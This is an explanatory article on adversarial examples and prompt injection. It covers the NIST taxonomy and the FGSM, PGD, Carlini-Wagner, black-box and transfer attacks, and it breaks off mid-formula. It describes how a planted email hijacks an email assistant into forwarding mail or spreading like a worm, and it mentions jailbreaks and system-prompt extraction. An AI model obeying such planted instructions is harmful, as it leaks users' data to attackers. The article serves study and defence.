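# Adversarial Examples and Their Relation to Prompt Injection in AI Security

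## Adversarial examples and their place among attacks on AI systems

Adversarial examples and prompt injection both attack an AI system through its input. The attacker changes only what the model receives, such as the pixels of a photograph or the text of an email, and leaves the system's software and trained model alone. Research on adversarial examples goes back to work on spam filters in 2004. Prompt injection is newer because it requires a language model that acts on the text it receives.

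The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The researchers took a photograph of a panda, which the image-recognition network GoogLeNet labelled correctly, and added a faint pattern to it. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon. A person cannot see the difference, because the pattern changed each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The pattern worked because the researchers had computed it from the network itself, whereas random static of the same strength would usually have had almost no effect.

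*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes a planted-email attack on a language model built into an email program. An attacker sends the user a message containing an instruction to forward certain emails to an address the attacker controls. When the user asks the assistant to go through the inbox, the model processes the attacker's message along with the others and forwards the emails. In a more harmful version, the instruction is to send similar messages to everyone in the user's contact list, so the attack spreads from inbox to inbox like a computer worm.

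An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model produce a wrong output, often one the attacker has chosen. An evasion attack uses adversarial examples against a model that is already trained and deployed. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that an AI agent will read. The pattern added to a panda image to fool a classifier means nothing to a person, while an instruction planted in an email is written in plain language. Researchers disagree about how fundamental this difference is.

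### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. It receives an image as a list of numbers, *x*, which record the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. The classifier's parameters, θ, are numbers set during training that determine how it turns *x* into a score for every label. It outputs the label with the highest score.

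Training relies on a loss, *J*(θ, *x*, *y*), a number that grows as the model's scores fit the correct label *y* less well. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would raise the loss, and how steeply. A training program moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction and repeats this over many examples. An attacker can instead hold θ fixed and take the gradient with respect to the image *x*, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the model's answer worse. The panda's pattern changes every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that raises the loss.

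The altered image is *x* + η, where *x* is the original image and η is the list of changes. The attacker usually works under a perturbation budget ε, meaning that no entry of η may exceed ε in either direction. A common budget for images is 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel. The budget is a rough proxy for whether a person would notice the changes.

If *f*(*x*) is the label that the classifier gives to *x*, an untargeted attack succeeds when *f*(*x* + η) ≠ *y*, where *y* is the correct label. A targeted attack succeeds only when *f*(*x* + η) = *t*, where *t* is a label the attacker chose beforehand. The panda attack was untargeted, because Goodfellow and colleagues increased the loss on the correct label without choosing "gibbon" as the target. Someone who wants to keep a face-recognition camera from recognising them needs only an untargeted attack, but someone who wants to pass for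 a particular employee needs a targeted one.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs access to a model's internals to compute a gradient exactly, so security researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and training settings. They call this a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. Their definition also includes knowledge of the defences, so it covers adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs to beat a particular defence.

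A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send it inputs and look at the outputs, as any customer of a cloud service can. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

Read literally, that last case means that anyone who downloads a freely available model is a grey-box attacker if the developer has kept the training data secret. But an attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the input from the parameters and architecture, without the training data, and researchers commonly call an attack white-box once the attacker has those two things.

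An attacker can create adversarial examples without access to the model's parameters. The attacker can estimate the gradient from the model's answers to many queries, or build the example on a surrogate model they control and rely on transfer, the tendency of an input built to fool one model to also fool another. Transfer was one of the field's early surprises. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that models with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example.

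### Language models and agents

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this to build a reply. Each step is a classification in which the labels are the tokens in the vocabulary, so a language model has a loss and a gradient, as GoogLeNet does.

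Developers who build an application on a language model usually write a system prompt, a block of instructions that the software puts before whatever the user types. In it, they might instruct the model to act as a financial assistant and keep its answers short. They may also connect the model to tools such as a web search, a code interpreter or the "send" command of an email program. To use a tool, the model outputs a request that names the tool and its inputs, and the surrounding software carries out the request.

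An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The software prompts the model, executes the tool request it returns, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats until the task is done. A stranger's email can therefore end up in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's system prompt and the user's request. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

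### From spam filters to neural networks

The early work on evasion dealt with spam filters, not images. Many spam filters of the early 2000s were linear classifiers. Such a filter gives each word a weight, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of ordinary mail. It blocks a message if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. In January 2004, at the MIT Spam Conference, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning filter could automatically learn which words to add to a spam message so that another filter would let it through. The same year, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues showed that spammers could defeat linear filters by inserting "good words", and at about the same time Lowd and Meek demonstrated adversarial examples against the same type of filter.

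Suppose an advertisement scores 5 and the filter blocks anything above 3. Adding three harmless words with a weight of −1 each lowers the score to 2, so the advertisement gets through with its original text intact.

This weakness seemed to be a fault of simple models, and until about 2013 many researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers, including neural networks, would be more robust. Then Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group independently found that an attacker could manipulate the output of such models by following the gradient. Vassilev and colleagues describe how the groups' aims differed. Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), that would move an image into a chosen class. They applied this to deep networks for image classification and coined the term "adversarial examples".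 Biggio's group worked on detectors that separate malicious from benign inputs. They pushed the model's score as far towards "benign" as they could, which yields the examples on which the model is most confidently wrong. They showed this on linear classifiers, support vector machines and small neural networks.

The image results changed how people understood the problem. Spammers had never needed to hide the words they added, since a message only had to arrive and still sell something. An altered photograph, however, could look identical to the original. Goodfellow and colleagues argued from this that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts that determine the correct label, and had instead built a "Potemkin village" that works on naturally occurring data and fails elsewhere. Adversarial examples thus became evidence about what neural networks learn, and many of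 the people who then took up the subject were not thinking about attackers.

### NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 works on adversarial machine learning from 2021 to July 2024. Their report is a taxonomy for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. It is voluntary guidance, but it gives the field a common vocabulary and classifies both adversarial examples and prompt injection.

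NIST has revised its taxonomy of these attacks several times. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was a first draft, which NIST replaced in 2023 with the series that includes the March 2025 edition. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next version, which concentrates on attacks on agents and the defences against them, and has a separate index of such attacks. The draft uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where earlier editions used "AI". Comments on it close on 18 December 2026. The categories that follow are from the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues, which NIST has corrected but not otherwise changed or withdrawn.

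It sorts attacks in five ways. The broadest is by type of system. Predictive AI outputs a label or a number, as a spam filter or GoogLeNet does, and generative AI produces content such as text or images. The second is by stage of the life cycle, either training or deployment.

The taxonomy also classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. An attack on availability keeps other people from using the system, for instance by feeding it inputs that make it slow and costly to run. An attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what it was designed to produce. An attack on privacy extracts information that the system should not reveal. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs.

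Capability describes which parts of the system the attacker can access or control, such as the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs to a deployed model, or only the query interface available to every user. For generative AI, it also includes "resource control", the ability to change documents, web pages or other material that the model takes in while it runs. The last of the five is the attacker's knowledge of the system, which ranges from full (white-box) to little or none (black-box).

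The taxonomy lists three large families of attack alongside adversarial examples and prompt injection. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data or the model itself before the model goes into service. Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model, such as whether a certain patient's record was in a medical dataset. Supply-chain attacks exploit a system's outside components, such as a ready-made model that a company downloads and builds on without knowing that someone has planted a hidden trigger in it.

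Evasion and prompt injection sit in different halves of the scheme:

| NIST's dimension | Evasion attack | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
| Stage | Deployment | Deployment |
| Attacker's goal | Integrity | Availability, integrity or privacy |
| Capability | Control of test data (the inputs to the model in service), or query access in the black-box case | Control of resources that the model reads |
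| Knowledge | White-box to black-box | White-box to black-box |

The row on goals shows the largest practical difference. An adversarial example makes a classifier give a wrong label, and the harm depends on what someone does with that label. An attacker who plants an instruction can ask for anything the agent is able to do. Vassilev and colleagues give examples that include instructions to do a long, pointless task before answering (availability), to omit certain sources from a summary (integrity), and to send a user's uploaded data to a web address the attacker controls (privacy).

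The division between the two halves is less firm than it looks in the table. Companies also use generative models for predictive tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and planting text in the review could then fall under either heading. The taxonomy classifies one attack on chatbots as evasion. In this attack, a user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot answers a question that it would have refused if the user had typed the word. The glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified input that causes "misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model, which, read broadly, would also cover the planted email.

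### Jailbreaks, direct injection and indirect injection

The full name of the attack in the email example is indirect prompt injection. People often confuse it with jailbreaks and direct prompt injection because all three can consist of a few sentences of ordinary text. You can tell them apart by asking who supplied the text and whose rules it breaks.

A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce output that its developer trained it to refuse. The user may present a forbidden request as role-play, or write it in an encoding that the model can decode but that its safety training did not cover. A jailbreak violates the developer's rules, and the people at risk are mostly outsiders who might be harmed by the information or content the user obtains.

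Direct prompt injection is user input that overrides the application developer's instructions. For example, a customer might get a bank's customer-service chatbot to print its confidential system prompt. This breaks the bank's rules, but the customer doesn't have to overcome any safety training, because customer-service instructions aren't dangerous. A jailbreak typed into the same chatbot can also be a direct prompt injection, since it overrides the bank's instructions as well as the model developer's training. Vassilev and colleagues classify both jailbreaks and direct prompt injections as "direct prompting attacks", meaning attacks by the system's main user.

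In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants text in something the agent will read. The attacker needs no account on the system, and the user is often the victim, as when the agent leaks the contents of the user's mailbox. Vassilev and colleagues list jailbreaking among the methods for indirect attacks, because planted text can use the same tricks as a user's prompt. The remedies overlap less. A company can ban a customer who keeps trying to jailbreak its model, but if it banned a customer whose session contained a planted email, it would punish someone who had done nothing wrong.

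This taxonomy excludes attacks on the servers and ordinary software around a model. Vassilev and colleagues restrict adversarial machine learning to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine-learning systems, and they leave the rest to the established classifications of computer security. For example, a thief who logs in to the mail server with a stolen password may take the same emails that the planted message was meant to obtain, but this theft falls outside the taxonomy because it doesn't involve the model.

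## How an adversarial input is computed

Computing an adversarial example is an optimisation problem: the attacker tries to raise the model's loss as far as possible while changing the input very little. Most papers since the one by Goodfellow and colleagues write the change as δ instead of η, and the loss as *L*. If *f*(*x* + δ) now stands for the model's scores on the altered input, and not just its top label, the problem is:

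maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In a targeted attack, the attacker minimises *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *t*) under the same limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that earlier attacks were all methods for maximising the loss within a limit, some more thorough than others. Attacks can therefore be compared by the loss they reach on the same model with the same ε, and a higher loss means a better attack.

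‖δ‖ is the size of the change, which researchers measure in several ways. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) also uses L0, the number of pixels that differ.

These measures can rank two changes in opposite orders of size. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. Shifting every value by 8/255, or about 0.031, gives an L∞ size of 0.031 and an L2 size of about 1.74. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives a size of 1 on both measures. This second change is smaller than the first by L2 but about 32 times larger by L∞. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such measure matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to say which is best.

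### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues computed the panda's pattern with what they called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇*L*)

To get ∇*L*, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, the attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss on the correct label, and works backwards through the layers, using the same procedure as in training. The attacker then keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every input value moves up or down by ε. The attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

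The attacker can discard the sizes of the slopes because the L∞ budget lets each brightness value change by up to ε, however much the others change. If the loss is linear, the attacker raises it most by changing every value by the full ε, even where the slope is slight. Under an L2 budget, all the values share one allowance, so the best step under the same assumption is along the gradient itself, with most of the change going to the values that affect the loss most.

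A linear classifier shows why such small changes add up. Suppose it multiplies each of 3,072 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. A certain photograph scores +0.5. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by ε = 8/255 and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.96. The score falls to about −0.46, so the classifier no longer answers "cat".

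If the attacker instead picks the direction of each change at random, the changes are as large as before, but most of them cancel out. The score typically moves by about 0.017 and stays close to +0.5. In general, with *n* inputs and an average weight of size *m*, the aligned change moves the score by ε*mn* and the random one by roughly ε*m*√*n*. The aligned change therefore moves the score about √*n* times as far, which is about 55 times here and more for a larger image.

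FGSM is exact for a linear model because the slope is the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of the digits altered with ε = 0.25. People can still read the altered digits because the originals are almost pure black and white. FGSM is an approximation for neural networks, which are not linear, but it still caused a small network to misclassify 89.4% of altered digits.

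The approximation fails when the slope changes partway through the step. This lowers the success rate most in targeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner used FGSM to try to make Inception v3, a Google image classifier with 1,000 labels, assign randomly chosen labels to photographs. They succeeded for 2% of the images, even though they let ε grow as large as necessary.

### Projected gradient descent

The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and look at the slope again after each one. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats this update:

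*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The symbol Π stands for projection, which brings the image back to the nearest point inside the budget whenever a step has carried it out. For an L∞ budget this is simple clipping: any value that has moved more than ε from the original goes back to exactly ε. (The attacker is climbing, but mathematicians call it descent because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

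Mądry and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, with steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. If the attack starts from the unaltered image, a brightness value pushed the same way each time reaches its limit after four steps. It stays there unless its slope later reverses, in which case it can move back, which FGSM doesn't allow. They tried FGSM and PGD on a network they had already hardened by adversarial training. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

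PGD can still miss the worst input, because a network's loss has many separate peaks and the attack may climb one while a higher one lies nearby. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on individual images, using 100,000 random starting points for each. The runs ended at different places, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they granted that a few isolated higher peaks could exist. A model's accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper bound on its true robustness, since PGD can't rule out a better attack that would lower the figure.

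*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) nevertheless calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. The method suits images because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount. Attacks on language models need a different kind of search because words can't be changed in such small steps.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

With PGD the attacker fixes a budget and does as much damage as fits inside it. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round: they fixed the result, a label *t* of their choice, and looked for the smallest change that produces it. Their L2 attack solves:

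minimise ‖δ‖² + *c* · *g*(*x* + δ)

The first term is the size of the change. The second is a penalty that stays above zero until the model gives label *t*. The penalty is based on the model's raw scores, called logits, and equals the highest score among the other labels minus the target's score. If "gibbon" is the target and scores 4 while "panda" scores 9, the penalty is 5. Once "gibbon" has the highest score, the penalty is zero and only the size of the change is left to minimise.

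The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the lowest total comes from leaving the image unchanged. If it is too large, the search moves too quickly towards the target and ends with a bigger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest *c* that still works is usually best, and they located it by a binary search of 20 rounds, each with up to 10,000 steps.

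They also had to keep every brightness value between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step can interfere with more elaborate optimisers, so they wrote each altered value as ½(tanh(*w*) + 1) and optimised *w* instead. Tanh stays between −1 and 1, so any *w* gives a valid image.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties, and the worst needed changes about three times as large as the best. The worst was cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, which earlier attackers had mostly used. When a network is confident, small changes in the input barely affect its cross-entropy, though they still affect its raw scores. The average slope of the cross-entropy penalty was about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the closest adversarial example, so no single value of *c* worked for the whole search.

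For every image they tried, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3 output a randomly chosen label. Their L∞ attack could produce any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which no one could see. Their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though none took more than a few minutes per image. An attacker can also require the target label's score to exceed every other label's by a set margin. Examples with such a margin need larger changes to the image, but Carlini and Wagner used them to fool a second network that they had not attacked directly.

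The linear classifier above shows the difference between the two approaches. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker lowers the score from +0.5 to −0.46. The smallest L∞ change that brings the score to zero is about 4.2/255, so about half of the budget was unnecessary.

### Attacks without the model's gradients

If a commercial service returns numerical scores, a black-box attacker can use them to estimate the gradient. The simplest method is to alter one brightness value at a time, query the service each time and record how the score changes. Inception v3 takes images with 268,203 values, so estimating a single gradient this way would take more than 250,000 queries.

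Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues changed all the pixel values at once in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). They queried the model with a random noise pattern added to the image, then with the same pattern subtracted. If the target label's score is higher with the pattern added, the pattern points partly in the direction that raises the score, and the difference between the two scores shows how steeply it rises. They averaged many patterns, each weighted by its score difference, to get a rough gradient for PGD. A rough estimate is enough because FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's signs, and getting most of them right works far better than guessing at random.

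They tested targeted attacks on Inception v3 with ε = 0.05, about 13/255, under three conditions:

| What the model returns | Share of images on which the attack succeeded | Median queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| A score for every label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the classifier returned only its top label, the researchers estimated a score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the classifier still returned the target label. This works, but it multiplies the number of queries. Clarifai, an image-recognition company, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time, beyond an initial allowance. At that rate, the median attack costs about $28 with full scores and about $6,500 with labels only.

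The same group made the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a few labels with scores on an unexplained scale. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports that the attack took roughly 20,000 queries for one image, with a rather visible perturbation (ε = 25.5/255).

Later methods save queries by not estimating a gradient. In *Square Attack* (2019), the attacker repeatedly changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps each change that helps. The next most efficient score-based attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times as many queries. On several models, this random search also beat PGD, which had full access to the gradients. PGD must have followed those gradients to a poor local maximum of the loss.

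For the case where only labels are available, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, found a neater approach than faking a score. Their Boundary Attack begins at the far end, with an image that the model already gets "wrong". For an untargeted attack this can be random static, and for a targeted one any photograph of the target class. From there the attacker walks towards the original image in small random steps:

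1. Take a small step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original.
2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
3. If the label is still wrong after that, keep the new image. Otherwise go back and draw another random step.

The image moves along the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes, towards the point on it nearest to the original. The attacker adjusts the length of the sideways steps so that about half of them keep the wrong label, which suggests that the boundary is nearly flat at that scale. On ImageNet classifiers, the final changes were about as small as those from the best gradient attacks, although Brendel and colleagues used only labels. They also ran the attack on two of Clarifai's commercial models, which recognise brands and celebrities.

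More recent label-only attacks mostly try to get the same result with fewer queries. Many of them compare candidate directions by measuring how far the image must move in each before the label flips, and each measurement takes a series of queries. *ADBA* (2024) replaces these measurements with a single comparison. The attacker moves the image the same distance in two directions, and if the label flips in only one, that direction is better, whatever its exact distance to the boundary.

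### Transfer from a surrogate

An attacker can avoid most of these queries by computing the adversarial image on a surrogate model and sending only the finished image to the target, but can't be sure beforehand that it will fool the target.

Much of the early evidence overstated how well attacks transfer from a surrogate model to a target, because researchers trained both on the same data. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, tried to attack large companies' services and realised that they knew neither the training data nor the architecture. They then ran 13,000 tests on simple two-way tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, in which the surrogate and target differed in the source of their photographs, their architecture or their balance between the classes. Each kind of mismatch made the attacks noticeably weaker. Simple image obfuscation, which needs no surrogate,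 was an effective alternative.

One remedy is to attack several surrogates at once, on the theory that a change that fools all of them exploits something they share with the target. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combined 20 surrogates with a few queries to the target, and used the target's answers to adjust each surrogate's weight. The attack changed Google Cloud Vision's top label for 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image and ε = 12/255. The comparison with 20,000 queries is not quite fair, because this attack was untargeted and any new top label counted as a success, even one close in meaning to the old one.

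Since then the targets have changed from classifiers to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. The usual surrogates are versions of CLIP, a freely available model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns every picture into a list of numbers, and pictures with similar content get similar lists. The attacker picks a target picture, say of two teddy bears, and alters the original picture until CLIP gives it nearly the same list as the target. The attacker hopes the commercial model will then also respond as if the altered picture showed teddy bears.

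*DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on commercial models with ε = 16/255, twice the common budget. The table gives the results for M-Attack, a 2025 method that optimises each image separately. Each figure is the share of test images for which the model's caption described the attacker's chosen content.

| Target model | One CLIP surrogate | Several CLIP surrogates |
|---|---|---|
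| GPT-4o | 65% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 89% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42% | 69% |

The attack was less effective against the newer model in each family, but it still worked on all five, and adding surrogates made it more effective against every one. AttackVLM, an earlier method that also uses CLIP, reached at most 3% on the same models, so most of the gain came from better optimisation rather than a new weakness in the targets. Successful attacks often produced captions that only loosely matched the attacker's text. Even with several surrogates, the average similarity was between 0.29 and 0.51 on a scale up to 1. An attacker can therefore use this method fairly reliably to make a model report a teddy bear, but will find it harder to make the model read out a particular sentence.

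### Universal perturbations

Each attack so far tailors its change to one input. A universal perturbation is a single δ that causes errors on most inputs. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (Kotyan, 2023) explains that the attacker optimises over the whole dataset instead of one image. In the notation above, the attacker maximises the average of *L*(*f*(*xᵢ* + δ), *yᵢ*) over many images *xᵢ*, using the same δ for all of them.

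For a linear classifier, finding one change that works on many images is the same task as fooling it on one. The worst change to the "cat" photograph depended only on the weights, so it also lowers the score of any other picture by 0.96. Any picture classified as "cat" with a score below 0.96 is then classified as something else. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that in neural networks, too, the direction of the change matters more than the starting image, so a change computed for one image often works on others.

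A universal perturbation is useful when an attacker can't prepare each image in advance, for example because the target is a live camera. The attacker can also compute it once and reuse it on any number of images. For their own method, DarkLLM, Sun and colleagues trained a small language model to convert an instruction such as "make the model see two stuffed bears" into a signal for a second network, which generates a corresponding pattern that doesn't depend on the image it will be added to. On the five models in the table, the patterns succeeded on 58.6% to 67.7% of images. These rates are well below M-Attack's on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but close to it on GPT-5-mini.

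The untargeted results depend heavily on the task. With ε = 12/255, DarkLLM's patterns and those of the strongest competing method, X-Transfer, each made CLIP models mislabel an average of 76.5% of images across seven datasets. When the task was captioning, neither method succeeded on more than 21%.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear classifier above, in which thousands of tiny changes add up. Developers deliberately use nearly linear components because they are easier to train. Before 2014, the usual guess was nearly the opposite, that deep networks are so flexible that they have odd pockets of error scattered between the training examples.

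"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" supports its linear explanation with evidence beyond the success of FGSM. One experiment moved a digit steadily along the FGSM direction and plotted the network's ten scores as ε grew. The scores changed linearly over long stretches, and the wrong label held over a wide range of ε, so the errors filled broad regions rather than small pockets. Another experiment compared a deep network with a shallow linear one on adversarial examples built for the deep one. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. This agreement is easy to explain if both networks have learned roughly the same linear weights, but hard to explain if errors are quirks of a single network.

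Carlini and Wagner also found that the target label's raw score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, as they moved in a straight line from an original image to its adversarial version.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation directly and found evidence against it. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined at creases, and the researchers calculated exactly how many pieces a straight path crosses. They reasoned that if the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece. The two lay on different pieces, and paths in the FGSM direction crossed more creases than random paths did. The researchers concluded that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The result does rule out the strict version, but the number of creases doesn't measure how sharp they are. A path with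 hundreds of slight bends can still be nearly straight, and Carlini and Wagner's correlation suggests that these paths are. Linearity still roughly explains why one-step attacks work, but it doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns no person can see.

A second explanation is that adversarial examples arise from high-dimensional geometry. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) sets out the argument for linear classifiers. The L2 distance from an image *x* to the decision boundary is |*w*·*x*|/‖*w*‖, where *w* is the list of weights. If *w* points in a random direction, this distance is typically about 1/√*n* of the length of *x*, where *n* is the number of inputs, or under 2% for 3,072 inputs. So in high dimensions, almost every point lies close to almost every boundary. A small step across the classifier's boundary is a problem only if it doesn't also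 cross the true boundary between the classes, because otherwise the image really has changed class. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, makes a related argument. Such arguments rest on idealised data, and a trained classifier's weights are not random, so it isn't obvious how much of the result carries over to photographs.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any quantity that can be computed from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst change the budget allows. The presence of ears, for example, is both useful and robust. But photographs also contain faint patterns that people can't see, which predict the label quite well but are reversed by a small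 change. Because training optimizes only for accuracy, the network learns both kinds of feature. On this view, an attacker creates an adversarial example by reversing the faint patterns while leaving robust features such as ears in place.

In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph slightly so that an ordinary network would give it a randomly chosen label, then relabelled the photograph to match. To a person, the new labels look wrong, with dogs labelled as ships and trucks as cats. The researchers trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. Only the adversarial changes connected the training pictures to their new labels, so those changes must have contained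 real information about what ships and cats look like.

Gabriel Goh objected that some visible traces of the new class might have leaked into the altered pictures, and he measured a small effect. A second version of the experiment addresses most of this objection. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues changed the labels by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, became a cat. A network that learned from what people can see would call every dog a cat and fail the ordinary test completely, but the new network scored 43.7% on it.

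They also ran the experiment in reverse, using a network hardened by adversarial training to rebuild each photograph so that it kept mainly the features the network relied on. Ordinary training on the rebuilt photographs produced a fairly robust classifier. This counts against the purely geometric explanation. The rebuilt photographs have as many pixels as the originals, so if the number of dimensions were the whole cause, the new classifier should have been as fragile as one trained on the originals.

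The account also explains transfer, since two networks trained on similar photographs will tend to find the same faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trained five architectures on the second mislabelled dataset, and the architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network. The account is also consistent with a result from Mądry and colleagues, who built PGD examples on an ordinarily trained copy of a network. Those examples reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.0%.

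Faint patterns in the data don't explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues accept this, and claim that faint patterns are enough to cause the problem, not that they are the only cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that don't rely on these patterns but exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Some faint patterns are also less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates patterns that are mere artefacts of a dataset from others that are small and meaningless alone but linked to visible, robust features.

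A neural network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and activating one disturbs others. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) reports three experiments on toy models and on ResNet18, a standard image network, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Superposition would explain why the changes look like noise, because the attacker reaches a feature through many unrelated ones that share its dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes a narrower claim, that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

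Superposition and faint patterns may describe the same process. Gorton and Lewis had observed that adversarial training reduces superposition but could not explain why. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes the network abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. On average, the dropped features had interfered with other features more than the retained ones did.

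## Attacks on deployed classifiers and what real attackers do

An attacker usually can't feed pixel values directly to a deployed classifier. A car's camera photographs a road sign from a changing distance and in changing light, and a malicious file must still run after someone has altered it. Many attacks that work in the laboratory fail because they don't survive changes in viewing conditions or because they break the file. Criminals also have simpler methods, and the best-documented criminal cases involve masks, wigs and blurred logos instead of changes computed from a model's gradients.

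### Objects that fool a camera from many angles

Early printed adversarial examples worked when a phone camera faced the page almost squarely. From other angles or in other light, the classifier often returned the correct label. The attacks in the previous section optimise δ for one exact set of pixel values, and a change in angle or lighting changes those values.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by a method they called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a range of views and looks for a single δ that works on average across all of them:

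minimise the average over *v* of *L*(*f*(*v*(*x* + δ)), *t*), subject to the average of *d*(*v*(*x* + δ), *v*(*x*)) ≤ ε

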